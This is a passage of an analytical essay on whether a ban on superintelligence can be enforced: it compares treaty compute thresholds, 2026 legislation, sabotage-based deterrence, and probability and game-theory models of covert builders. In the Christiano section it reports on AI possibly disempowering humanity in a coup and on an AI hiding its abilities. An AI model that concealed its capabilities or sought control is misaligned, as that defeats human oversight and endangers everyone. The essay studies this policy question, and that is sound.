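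A member that wants to leave must give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this would be hard to enforce. North Korea, for example, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. Scher and colleagues cite many earlier treaties as models for individual articles, but say these show only that governments can adopt such measures, and don't guarantee that the measures would work for AI.

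Scher and colleagues also worry that the plan may be too permissive. Because it leaves AI chips in existence, a government that broke the agreement might build a superintelligence before others could intervene. If governments destroyed the chips and dismantled the supply chain, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild them. But the world would lose the benefits of existing AI, and Scher and colleagues think strong verification makes that sacrifice unnecessary.

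### How the thresholds compare

Other proposals use the same chokepoint but set very different limits. Koopmanschap and Barten compare the MIRI draft with three proposals from 2025: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre. The H100 counts for the last two proposals in the table are conversions based on the chip's peak speed.

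| Proposal | Training banned above | Training licensed or monitored above | Clusters banned above | Clusters licensed or monitored above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | no limit given | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | no limit given | no limit given | no limit given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | about 10,000 H100s | about 100 H100s |
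| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | about 100,000 H100s | about 1,000 H100s |

The loosest ban on training allows 1,000 times as much compute as the strictest. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, and research is not effectively limited, builders who keep to the strictest ban could match what the loosest permits today in a little over six years.

A ban at 10²⁷ FLOP would still allow runs about as large as the rough estimate for Claude Mythos Preview. With better algorithms, such runs could produce further successors, so a lot would depend on whether the licensing authority refused them. At the 40 per cent efficiency assumed earlier, the largest cluster that Aguirre permits would complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about 290 days. The largest that Miotti and colleagues permit would need about eight years, so their limit on cluster size makes the real limit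 on training much stricter than the headline figure. Al Ramiah and colleagues set a higher threshold for their ban than the MIRI draft does, and specify no lower band in which developers would need a licence.

The proposals also have different gaps. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, neither Al Ramiah and colleagues nor Aguirre includes measures for finding hidden chips. Miotti and colleagues would use satellites and monitor power consumption, but their plan has no export controls on chips and doesn't track chip production. The MIRI draft covers both, but it requires finding clusters of as few as 17 chips. A low threshold leaves more room for error about what is dangerous, but enforcers must search many more places. Koopmanschap and Barten expect finding hidden chips to be the first task to become unworkable as the compute needed falls.

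### Political support in 2026

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues believed their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it then. They also said the political will for it did not exist. Since then, legislators in Britain and the United States have proposed national bans.

On 8 September 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI had drafted, in the House of Commons. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the bill defines superintelligence by its effects, as AI that can seriously damage national security because it can subvert or displace the authorities. Unlike FLOP, those effects couldn't be measured by a regulator before training. But the bill would also allow monitoring and restriction of "precursors", meaning resources or inputs that could contribute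 to a superintelligence, and these powers could cover chips and large training runs.

The government declined to support the bill, though *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that it was exploring narrower measures on national security. A week later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the bill (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Parliament scheduled the second reading for 13 November. Mondaq, in *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, expected the bill to go little further because bills from individual members rarely become law without government support.

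US Senator Bernie Sanders announced legislation on 3 September to permanently ban superintelligence and renewed his call for a pause in advanced AI development, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The News International's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban superintelligent AI, create federal AI agency* (2026) reports that he and Representative Greg Casar had introduced the bill by 23 September. The bill is unlikely to pass because Republicans hold a majority in Congress and it conflicts with the White House's plans for AI, according to Mynet's Turkish news report *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi*.

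Even if both bills became law, they would close only the routes that run through two countries, so both would require their governments to seek a worldwide treaty. Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, wants to start with agreements between pairs of countries, backed by the West's control over chips, and rejects the idea of a global regulator. His plan would require less of governments than the MIRI draft, which gives a central body power over training and research. But the West's control over chips gives it less leverage over China as Chinese factories improve, whereas the MIRI draft makes China one of the enforcers.

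Scher and colleagues also sketch a gradual path to their agreement. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration and limited disclosures, then set up secure lines between officials and notify each other of major training runs. After testing ways to verify how chips are used, they would negotiate binding limits. Earlier arms control developed in a similar way, and the two countries reached an understanding in 2024 on restricting AI's control over nuclear weapons. But this path takes time, and in Persuasion Miotti warns that within a few years the resources needed to build superintelligence could become too small to monitor.

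## The view that prevention does not have to be perfect

The pessimists and the supporters of chip controls agree that one missed route could ruin a ban. Two other groups of writers disagree. One thinks states can restrain the few projects that matter by threatening to sabotage them, without a treaty or searching every building. The other thinks the first builder to succeed would gain less than the pessimists fear, so the world could survive if prevention failed.

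### Deterrence by sabotage

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) published *Superintelligence Strategy*. The paper argues that no great power would stand by while a rival built superintelligence. A state that had it alone might develop weapons that overcame its rivals' nuclear forces, and a state that lost control of it would endanger everyone, so rivals have a reason to wreck the project before it succeeds. A government that expects this has less reason to start.

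Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers hold back because each could still destroy the other after being attacked. Under MAIM, a state acts before its rival succeeds. It might begin with covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run, then move on to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres, and finally wider hostilities. Starting with the milder steps gives the rival a chance to back down.

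The clearest trigger they offer is an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research with no human involvement. This is AL5 on Epoch AI's scale, a level Anthropic's research had not reached by August 2026.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer several critics of MAIM in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, and say it only needs to delay superintelligence for some years, until states can agree on a verifiable system. They also think a state can deter a rival that doesn't know who would attack, because the risk of sabotage still discourages the rival.

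If they are right, prevention is a much smaller task. Enforcers would watch a handful of huge projects and could ignore most of the routes that a complete ban has to block. But the threat works only on builders that rivals can find and that have something to lose, so it does little against a small covert project or a group with no country to protect.

### What deterrence needs

For the threat to work, rivals must see the project in time, recognise that it is dangerous, be able to stop it, and convince the builder that going ahead isn't worth the consequences. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) finds problems with all four requirements. David Abecassis, who wrote it, also worked on the MIRI draft treaty, but MIRI published the essay in a series whose authors speak only for themselves.

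Abecassis thinks that waiting for fully automated research leaves almost no margin for error, because a recursion might produce superintelligence before a rival could identify the recursion and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. That would be long enough to act if rivals notice the start. But the start may be hard to notice because automation increases in small steps. Claude's share of Anthropic's research grew quickly in 2026, yet no single week of such growth obviously justifies an attack. Abecassis compares this to "salami slicing", in which an aggressor takes a little at a time and never gives the other side a clear reason to respond.

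Drawing the line earlier, at the abilities that make automated research possible, has other problems. A model that is better at programming will usually be better at AI research too, even if its developer didn't intend this. Developers can't reliably predict a new model's abilities, and they often extend them after training by improving the software around the model. A foreign government has to judge all this largely through spying.

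*Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. Abecassis considers this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish something it can't see, and it would need the inspections to see it.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence doesn't require precise lines. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival appears willing to test how destructive it would have to be. Laws also restrain people despite using vague words such as "reasonable". If talks fail to make a line clear, a small attack can show the rival that it has crossed one. These are good reasons to think that a threat can be vague about the response. They help less when the state making the threat is unsure what its rival has done. Everyone notices when a power grid fails, but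 outsiders may see no change when a research team stops needing its human supervisors.

Even a state that knows exactly what to attack may only delay an AI project. Developers watch training runs closely and can return to an earlier saved copy if someone corrupts a run. Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 per cent of those it could have reached, according to the MIRI essay. AI chips are spread across many buildings with different operators, who could cut the power once they noticed an attack. In the AI war games that Abecassis describes, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's projects, but both continued more slowly. He admits that the sample is small.

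Hendrycks and Khoja are more confident that sabotage would work. Frontier data centres cost billions of dollars and give off too much heat to be easily built underground. Security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Defending against all of this would take time and money that a company in a race would rather spend on research.

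If attacks destroy six months' worth of progress every year, a superintelligence project takes twice as long to finish. If they destroy nine months' worth, it takes four times as long. Only attacks that undo work as fast as the builder can do it stop the project completely. How much delay matters depends on the aim, so Abecassis has a strong argument against anyone who expects sabotage to prevent superintelligence forever, but a weaker one against Hendrycks and Khoja, who want to gain some years.

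The threat of delay may also fail to deter a government that believes superintelligence would bring permanent security and that losing the race would mean subjugation. Such a government might respond only to threats against its wider economy or armed forces, and Abecassis warns that these carry a much higher risk of war. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, add that a government which stops its own project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys, so it might as well try to build superintelligence.

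Hendrycks and Khoja say the threat is useful even against such a government. The government would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, which would leave less for research, and it might choose slower methods to avoid provoking an attack. If it hardened its project and refused to negotiate, its rivals would at least know its intentions. Hendrycks and Khoja don't believe that a state expecting this response would race whatever the consequences. Abecassis himself notes that leaders who dislike risk might give up a huge prize if they were likely enough to lose their investment. But the same uncertainty could frighten them into moving first.

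Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, puts numbers on the argument for a case where the United States leads and China threatens sabotage. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it does, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China will attack effectively enough to delay American AI by at least six months. If that happens too, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that all three happen.

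Delaney presents this figure as the chance that MAIM slows AI by six months or more. By his definitions, though, the first two steps are enough for such a delay, and their combined probability is 42 per cent. The lower figure is the chance that the United States also gives way. Both figures are one person's judgements, and neither covers how long a resulting standoff would last. Delaney thinks its length depends on verification, because a state that can't tell whether its rival is complying has a reason to break out first.

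MAIM would also encourage some odd behaviour. Delaney notes that people who want it to work might build data centres far from cities, so that attacks would kill fewer people, and avoid the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals could watch and interfere. But weaker security could increase the number of builders, since a spy who can sabotage a model may also be able to steal it.

Abecassis proposes to keep deterrence but draw the line earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in data centres. A satellite or an inspector can see these more easily than a change in a research team. Hendrycks and Khoja are also open to earlier lines once better inspection makes them enforceable. Deterrence would then be a way to enforce chip controls rather than an alternative to them. This would bring both positions close to the MIRI draft, which backs its chip controls with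 similar threats.

### Whether weaker systems give warning and protection

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky describes a world that gets only one try at a sufficiently powerful AI. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, accepts much of the case for alarm in his June 2022 reply, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He thinks there is a good chance that powerful AI will permanently disempower humanity, possibly in an abrupt coup, and that people would have very little hope of keeping control if an incredibly powerful unaligned AI were running on a server farm. He also calls "don't build powerful AI systems" a difficult policy to carry out, because countries have often failed to cooperate on easier problems with clear stakes.

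Christiano disagrees with Yudkowsky about what the world will look like when such an AI arrives. Yudkowsky often imagines a system that can easily invent molecular machines and use them to overpower everyone. Christiano expects people to have built many slightly weaker systems first. By the time one AI could overpower everyone this way, others would already have either killed people by more ordinary means or greatly advanced human science and technology. He doubts that an AI could hide its abilities throughout this period, since training rewards impressive performance and would select against a system that held back.

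Christiano applies the same reasoning to self-improvement. He expects AI to improve AI by doing research much as people do, and to get better at it gradually, so he sees no special point at which a system becomes "smart enough to improve itself". AI that can double the pace of AI research should also be able to speed up alignment work a great deal, though he acknowledges that this doesn't solve alignment.

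For this reason Christiano rejects the search for a single pivotal act. He argues that aligned AI systems could lower the risk in several smaller ways, by advancing alignment research, demonstrating the danger convincingly, and using resources that an unaligned AI might otherwise have used to grow explosively. He adds that an AI company with enough power to restrict the world's computers by force could also impose a new world order, and that existing states would rightly treat it as a threat to their existence.

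Gradual progress can still be fast. Christiano expects that once AI has large effects, it will transform the world beyond recognition within years, and he sees a real chance that this will take only months. His argument depends on people having useful weaker systems and using them for defence in time. He doesn't claim in the post that competing builders will be close behind the leader.

By late 2026, one of Christiano's predictions could almost be tested. METR estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had nearly doubled, and Christiano had expected AI to be a great help with alignment at about that point. METR's estimate is based on scores on tests of ability, so it doesn't show whether alignment research has sped up as much. Anthropic decided to delay its next main training stage, partly to work on alignment, which suggests that the company did not think this work had kept up on its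 own.

A reply published with *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* (2023) predicts that AI will improve gradually and predictably until it can do research by itself, then move rapidly to superintelligence unless someone interrupts it. On this view, the difficulty is stopping at a system that is good enough to help with defence but not yet far beyond people. Years of steady progress would not disprove this view, because it also predicts steady progress until AI can do research by itself.

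### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject most of what Christiano and Yudkowsky agree on. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades while people stayed in charge. They consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent and reject scenarios in which AI suddenly becomes far more capable.

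Their argument separates inventing new methods, developing products, and deciding to use those products. Each stage has its own speed limit. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station because they had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but most used it rarely, so it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

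Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. Epic, a hospital software supplier, built a sepsis-prediction tool that did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool had learned partly from whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, which often meant the doctor had already recognised the problem. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because safety limited how quickly developers could expand each round of testing on real roads.

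Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that benefits and risks come mainly from how people deploy AI, and much less from how fast developers improve it. If so, a company that secretly builds a better model has little effect until it puts the model to use, and it must do that amid rules, habits and other people's defences. They favour resilience, which is society's ability to withstand and recover from attacks and accidents. They argue that drastic measures to stop superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

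In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor answer a writer who accepts that the economic evidence fits the view of AI as a normal technology. The writer still fears AI's growing abilities in hacking and biology, and wants governments to restrict which models companies may release. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to strengthen defences without giving governments that power, though they acknowledge that governments have been reluctant to pay for such measures. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan says the world has "work to do" to prepare for catastrophic risks but is on track.

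Most of Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence concerns cautious organisations that adopt a tool for ordinary work. A criminal who wants to break into a hospital does not wait, as the hospital does, for proof that software is safe. AI research is another exception, because it takes place inside companies that can change their own procedures. Claude spread through Anthropic's research much faster than electric motors spread. Narayanan and Kapoor allow that methods might improve arbitrarily fast, so their case depends on whether a very capable AI can do serious damage before the rest of society has adopted it.

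The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the effects of advanced AI, disputes much of this in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group denies that advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists, that progress faces strict speed limits, that superintelligence is meaningless or impossible, and that people can stay safe by controlling an AI whose goals are wrong.

Scher and colleagues object to relying on resilience because they expect some AI-enabled attacks to move too fast for any defence. For example, one AI might find a flaw in a widely used program and another might write the repair within the hour, but every hospital, bank and water company still has to install it. An attacker needs only one that hasn't. Defence, like prevention, can therefore be only as strong as its weakest link. The two differ in how much harm a failure does. A society can lose one water company for a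 week and recover, so imperfect defences still help a lot against ordinary attacks. They help much less against an engineered pandemic, which might spread everywhere from one release, or against an AI that searches all the defences at once for the weakest point.

### Whether the first builder would pull away

If rivals stay close to the leader, no single success gives one builder control over the rest. In their critique of MAIM, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Delaney doubt that one country could gain a decisive lead, since American and Chinese AI are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that automated research could turn a lead of months into an enormous one, and quote Dario Amodei's remark that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". The remark shows what the head of a leading company expects, but companies have an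 interest in persuading investors that being first will be profitable.

The same lead in months can produce very different leads in capability. Suppose the leader automates its research six months before its nearest rival. If automation doubles the pace of research, the leader makes a year's worth of progress, at the old rate, before the rival automates its own research. If automation multiplies the pace by ten, the leader makes five years' worth.

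What happens next depends on how much further research improves AI methods. In a simple model, A = Iʳ, where A is the efficiency of AI methods, I is the total research effort that has gone into them, and r measures the return on that effort. Once AI does all the research, running on a fixed stock of chips, better methods allow more research on the same chips, so I grows at a rate proportional to A. Each doubling of A then takes 2^((1 − r)/r) times as long as the one before.

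If r is 1.5, each doubling takes about 79 per cent as long as the last, and progress accelerates until something else limits it. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes about 35 per cent longer than the last, and progress slows even though AI does all the work. A rival with the same chips follows the same curve six months later, so the ratio between the two builders' capabilities grows without limit when r is above 1, stays the same when r equals 1, and shrinks when r is below 1.

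Nobody can yet observe r under these conditions, because no developer has fully automated its research. The model also assumes that no other input limits the pace of research. But experiments need time on scarce chips. The rule behind the earlier estimate for Anthropic also implies that speeding up 55 per cent of the work can make the whole at most about 2.2 times as fast, however quickly AI does its share. An explosion would require AI to take over or avoid nearly all of the remaining 45 per cent.

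METR's estimate is the closest thing to a measurement of this feedback, but it compares Anthropic's recent pace with its own past pace, so it can't show whether the acceleration will compound or level off. The estimate falls when analysts include models from other companies. That could mean Anthropic is speeding up more than its competitors, as it would early in a breakaway, or just that the other models change the earlier trend analysts use to measure the speed-up.

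Even a large lead might not let one state dominate the others. Delaney points out that nuclear powers can disconnect their command systems from outside networks, and that an attempt to disable every missile would probably miss some. Dozens of surviving warheads would be enough to make the leading state cautious. But a country with far fewer chips might be unable to keep up even with a similarly good model, such as one stolen from the leader, because it could run fewer copies.

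Close competition also gives no protection if the danger comes from AI that its makers can't control. Two companies a month apart may use similar methods and make the same mistake. The second system would then add to the danger, unless its makers had learned from the first how to avoid the mistake.

A ban also complicates the argument from gradual progress. Christiano imagines a world in which developers keep building stronger systems and defenders have access to them. Under a lasting ban, law-abiding defenders would have only the models that existed when it began. A covert builder could move ahead of them, and could get further ahead if the ban was more effective at stopping everyone else. The builder would still have to pass through weaker stages, but nobody else would learn from those stages unless the project was discovered.

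## How the odds of one success add up, and when they do not

The pessimistic argument gets much of its force from simple arithmetic. Suppose n builders each make one attempt at a banned successor, and each attempt succeeds with the same probability p. Each then fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one makes no difference to the chances of another, the probability that they all fail is 1 − p multiplied by itself n times. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore

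P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success (p), the chance of at least one success (P) is 9.6 per cent for 10 attempts, 63 per cent for 100 and 99.3 per cent for 500. A success becomes more likely than not at the 69th attempt. To hold P to 10 per cent over 100 attempts, enforcers must keep each attempt's chance of success to about 0.1 per cent, or stop about 999 attempts in every 1,000.

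When the chances are unequal, the probability of no success is the product of the separate probabilities of failure. Suppose 99 small projects each have a 0.1 per cent chance and one large project has a 20 per cent chance. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 28 per cent. Stopping the large project would cut it to about 9 per cent, while stopping all 99 small ones would only cut it to 20 per cent. Supporters of deterrence can therefore defend concentrating on a few huge projects, if the small ones do have such poor chances.

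The letter n can also stand for years. A ban with a 1 per cent chance of failing each year has a 63 per cent chance of failing within a century, and will fail eventually. But if the yearly chance starts at 10 per cent and halves every year, the total chance of failure never exceeds 19 per cent. Eventual failure is certain only if the yearly chances add up without limit. Cheaper training raises the yearly chance and better monitoring lowers it, so the outcome depends on which improves faster.

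### An attempt as a chain of steps

A covert project has to succeed at every step, just as enforcers have to stop every builder. Suppose the project has to obtain chips, house and power them unnoticed, recruit people who will keep quiet, finish the training run, and end up with a working model. If it has a 50 per cent chance of getting through each of these five steps, its chance of completing them all is 0.5⁵, or about 3.1 per cent.

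If a project must pass five independent steps, each with a 50 per cent chance of success, its overall chance is about 3 per cent. One hundred such projects, if independent of one another, would still produce at least one success 96 per cent of the time. But if enforcers cut the chance at each step to 25 per cent, so that one builder in four still got through, each project's chance would fall to about 0.1 per cent. The chance of at least one success among the 100 would then fall to about 9 per cent.

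A series of checks works less well if the checks mostly catch incompetent builders. Suppose half the builders have an 80 per cent chance at each step and the other half only 20 per cent. Half of all builders pass the first step, but most of these are the capable ones, who will probably pass each later step too. The average project then has a 16 per cent chance of completing all five steps. Builders also do better when they can retry a failed step, as a team can when its training run crashes. With three tries at each 50 per cent step, a project completes all five 51 per cent of the time.

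Builders rarely get another try after enforcers discover them. Computer security has a close parallel. Specialists often cite the defender's dilemma, that an intruder needs to exploit only one victim to compromise a whole organisation. In TaoSecurity's *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma* (2009), the security instructor Richard Bejtlich points out that intruders have a dilemma too, because the defender needs to detect only one sign of their presence to begin responding, and they leave more signs as they spread to more machines.

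Compounding also works against a builder who is trying to stay hidden. If a project leaves m traces, and enforcers notice each one independently with probability q, the project stays hidden with probability (1 − q)ᵐ. If q is 5 per cent, a project that leaves 20 traces has a 36 per cent chance of staying hidden, and one that leaves 60 has a less than 5 per cent chance. But the chances of noticing each trace may not be independent. A builder who has bribed the local inspectors, for example, may hide all the traces at once.

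Bejtlich acknowledges that detection depends on how much the defender can see, which is often outside a security team's control because other departments own the computers. Enforcers of an AI ban have the same problem because companies and states own the data centres. In TaoSecurity's *Incident Detection Paradigms* (2009), he adds that intruders generally can't hide perfectly and for ever. Those who stay briefly and take little are harder to catch, but he considers this good for the defence because they also achieve less. A small, short training run is also harder to catch and achieves less today, but better algorithms will let small runs achieve more.

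To stop a project, enforcers must act against it as well as detect it. If they detect 95 per cent of projects but act against only 80 per cent of those, 24 per cent get through.

### When routes share a chokepoint

Supporters of chip controls reject the assumption that attempts are independent, because they think every route depends on the same few suppliers. Suppose controls on those suppliers block every route for as long as they hold, and have a 90 per cent chance of holding. The chance that anyone succeeds then can't exceed 10 per cent, however many builders try. If each builder has an independent 1 per cent chance once the controls fail, the overall chance that at least one succeeds is 6.3 per cent with 100 builders and 9.9 per cent with 500.

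That ceiling disappears if some routes bypass the chokepoint. If 10 of the 100 builders can manage without the controlled chips, and each has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of the 100 succeeds rises to about 15 per cent. It approaches 100 per cent as the number of such builders grows.

The period that the 90 per cent covers also matters. One figure may cover the whole life of the ban if the doubt is about whether a control works at all, for example whether inspectors can tell what a chip is doing. But if the doubt is about events that could happen in any year, such as a hostile government taking power, the risk compounds. A chokepoint with a 10 per cent chance of failing each year has a 35 per cent chance of lasting ten years.

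Enforcers can add a second control, but defences can also fail together. Two independent controls that each fail 10 per cent of the time both fail only 1 per cent of the time. But if both depend on the same coalition, which has a 5 per cent chance of collapsing, the chance of losing both rises to about 6 per cent. A third control of the same kind would reduce it only to about 5 per cent, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the coalition collapsing, which would disable all three.

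*Conflicts with Multiple Battlefields* (Kovenock and Roberson, 2010), an economics paper on conflicts with several fronts, uses the term "infrastructure investment" for spending that strengthens every front at once, as a command centre might. If protecting one front costs c per unit of strength, and raising all n fronts together costs less than n × c, the shared investment is the cheaper way to give every front a minimum level of protection. With 100 routes to guard, a shared control could be worth buying if it cost less than 100 times as much as guarding a single route.

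In their models, however, the outcome on each front is still independent of the others. A shared investment makes it cheaper to lower p, but the remaining chances still compound. More inspectors in every country would help a ban in this way. A control on chip factories could do more, because if it holds, all the routes that need those chips fail together.

### When nobody knows the true odds

The calculations above treat p as a known number, but nobody knows it. Whatever makes success hard for one builder also probably makes it hard for others. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that p is zero because the ban leaves no workable route to a dangerous system, and a 10 per cent chance that p is 10 per cent. The average is still 1 per cent, but 100 attempts have only about a 10 per cent chance of producing a success, because success is almost certain if p is 10 per cent and impossible otherwise.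 Putting the average into the formula would wrongly give 63 per cent.

Using the average value of p can overstate the chance of at least one success, but never underst: it cannot understate it. The chance that all n attempts fail, (1 − p)ⁿ, curves upwards as a function of p, so its average over the possible values of p is at least as high as its value at the average p. The size of the error depends on how uncertain p is. If p is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5 per cent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 59 per cent, close to the 63 per cent given by the average p of 1 per cent.

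Shared uncertainty also means that people can learn from failures. In the example with a 10 per cent chance that p is 10 per cent, 20 failed attempts would reduce that chance to about 1.3 per cent. The next builder's chance of success would then be about 0.13 per cent, down from 1 per cent. If everyone had known from the beginning that p was 1 per cent, 20 failures would not have changed that estimate. A success would also teach people something, because it would show that the ban leaves a workable route and that the next builder's chance is 10 per cent.

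For AI, this reasoning favours enforcers only while conditions stay the same. Twenty failures with this year's algorithms are weak evidence about an attempt with the algorithms of five years from now. Past failures also can't reassure anyone who doesn't know about them, and covert builders don't announce theirs.

### When builders choose their route

Builders look for open routes instead of choosing at random. Suppose enforcers have completely closed nine of ten routes, and the tenth gives a builder a 10 per cent chance of success. If ten builders each pick a route at random, each has a 1 per cent chance, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 9.6 per cent. If all ten find the open route, that chance rises to 65 per cent. Controls that are strong on average can therefore still leave a high chance that someone succeeds.

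Relying on the same gap also carries risks for the builders. If enforcers close it, all ten fail together, and the search for it may expose them. Each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, and game theory offers a way to work out that choice.

In *Asymmetric Conflict*, the economists Clark and Konrad (2007) analysed a game between an attacker who needs to win only one of n fronts and a defender who must hold them all. Both sides choose at the same time how much to spend on each front. If the attacker spends x on a front and the defender spends y, the defender holds it with probability y/(x + y). Each front is decided independently, each extra unit of effort costs the same, and neither side gets its money back. The attacker receives a prize worth a for winning at least one front, and the defender receives one worth d for holding them all.

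In equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its plan alone, the result depends on the two prizes and the number of fronts. If d is at least (n − 1) × a, both sides spread their spending evenly. The defender spends d/a times as much as the attacker, so it holds each front with probability d/(a + d), and all of them with probability

(d/(a + d))ⁿ.

If d is smaller than (n − 1) × a, the defender surrenders with probability 1 − d/((n − 1) × a), spending nothing on any front. It can't profit from fighting every time, because the attacker would then spend enough to make defence a net loss. It shouldn't surrender every time either, because the attacker would then spend almost nothing and a small defence would succeed.

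Suppose the defender values holding all the fronts 20 times as much as the attacker values breaking through. With 5 fronts, the defender holds them all 78 per cent of the time. With 21, it does so 36 per cent of the time. With more than 21, it sometimes surrenders instead of fighting. With 100, it fights 20 per cent of the time and wins 37 per cent of those fights, so it holds all the fronts about 7 per cent of the time.

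If the defender sometimes surrenders, its average gain is zero, because fighting uses up as much as it can expect to win. Clark and Konrad found that with enough fronts, this happens even if the defender has an advantage on each one. A government in that position might rationally decide not to enforce a ban, even if it wanted the ban to succeed.

Kovenock and Roberson also describe a version without luck, in which whoever commits more to a front always wins it, as in an auction where losers still pay their bids. The attacker then hits at most one front, chosen at random, with a random amount of force. The defender has to cover every front or none and varies its effort so that the attacker can't predict how much force will be enough.

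### How people play these games

Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2018), in *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks*, tested the two versions on 96 students at Purdue University. Half played the lottery version and half played the auction version. Both versions had four fronts, which the instructions neutrally called "boxes". Each student played 40 rounds against changing opponents, half as attacker and half as defender. A defender who held all four fronts won 200 tokens. The prize for an attacker who took at least one front was 40 tokens in half the rounds and 80 in the others. Players did not get back any tokens they spent, and the experimenters paid them in cash for four rounds picked at random.

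| Version | Attacker's prize | Attacker wins (predicted) | Attacker wins (observed) | Attacker hits at most one front | Defender covers all four | Defender covers none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 40 | 52% | 51% | 54% | 92% | 5% |
| Lottery | 80 | 74% | 68% | 51% | 84% | 12% |
| Auction | 40 | 40% | 33% | 89% | 87% | 6% |
| Auction | 80 | 69% | 68% | 81% | 62% | 30% |

The observed results were close to the predicted ones. Attackers won about half the rounds or more in three of the four settings, even though the defender's prize was always at least two and a half times as large as theirs. Defenders mostly behaved as predicted. When the attacker's prize was 80, for example, defenders were predicted to abandon all four fronts in 17 per cent of lottery rounds and 37.5 per cent of auction rounds, and they did so in 12 and 30 per cent.

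In the lottery version, attackers should have attacked all four fronts in every round, but they did so in only 24 per cent of rounds with the smaller prize and 32 per cent with the larger. In more than half the rounds they attacked one front or none. Kovenock and colleagues think people naturally concentrate on the number of victories they need, which here is one. This habit seems to have reduced the attackers' earnings. With the smaller prize, attacks on a single front earned an average of 3.8 tokens and attacks on all four earned 6.7, if players who spent wildly are excluded. The difference almost disappears when they are included.

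Both sides also spent too much. In the lottery version, average spending was 21 to 47 per cent above the prediction. Defenders facing the larger prize should have broken even on average, but lost 14 tokens a round.

These results suggest that a quiet period is not necessarily a sign of safety. Kovenock and colleagues note that terrorist campaigns are fairly rare. Other researchers attribute this to terrorists' lack of resources, but Kovenock's team argues that an attacker who needs only one success has little reason to attack everywhere all the time. In the auction version with the smaller prize, attackers did nothing in 28 per cent of rounds. If covert AI builders behave similarly, enforcers could see very few attempts while facing a serious threat.

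### When attempts come one after another

In both versions of the game, the players choose once and then see the result. But enforcers of a ban would see some attempts fail before others began, and could learn from them. Suppose p starts at 1 per cent, and each caught attempt helps enforcers cut the next builder's chance by a twentieth. The chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is then 18 per cent instead of 63, and further attempts add almost nothing to it.

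Builders can learn from failures as well. If each failure raises the next builder's chance by a twentieth, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is almost 90 per cent, compared with about 40 per cent if nobody learns. Enforcers have an advantage if they share the details of each case only among themselves while rival builders hide their methods from one another. But if many builders start at once, neither side has time to learn.

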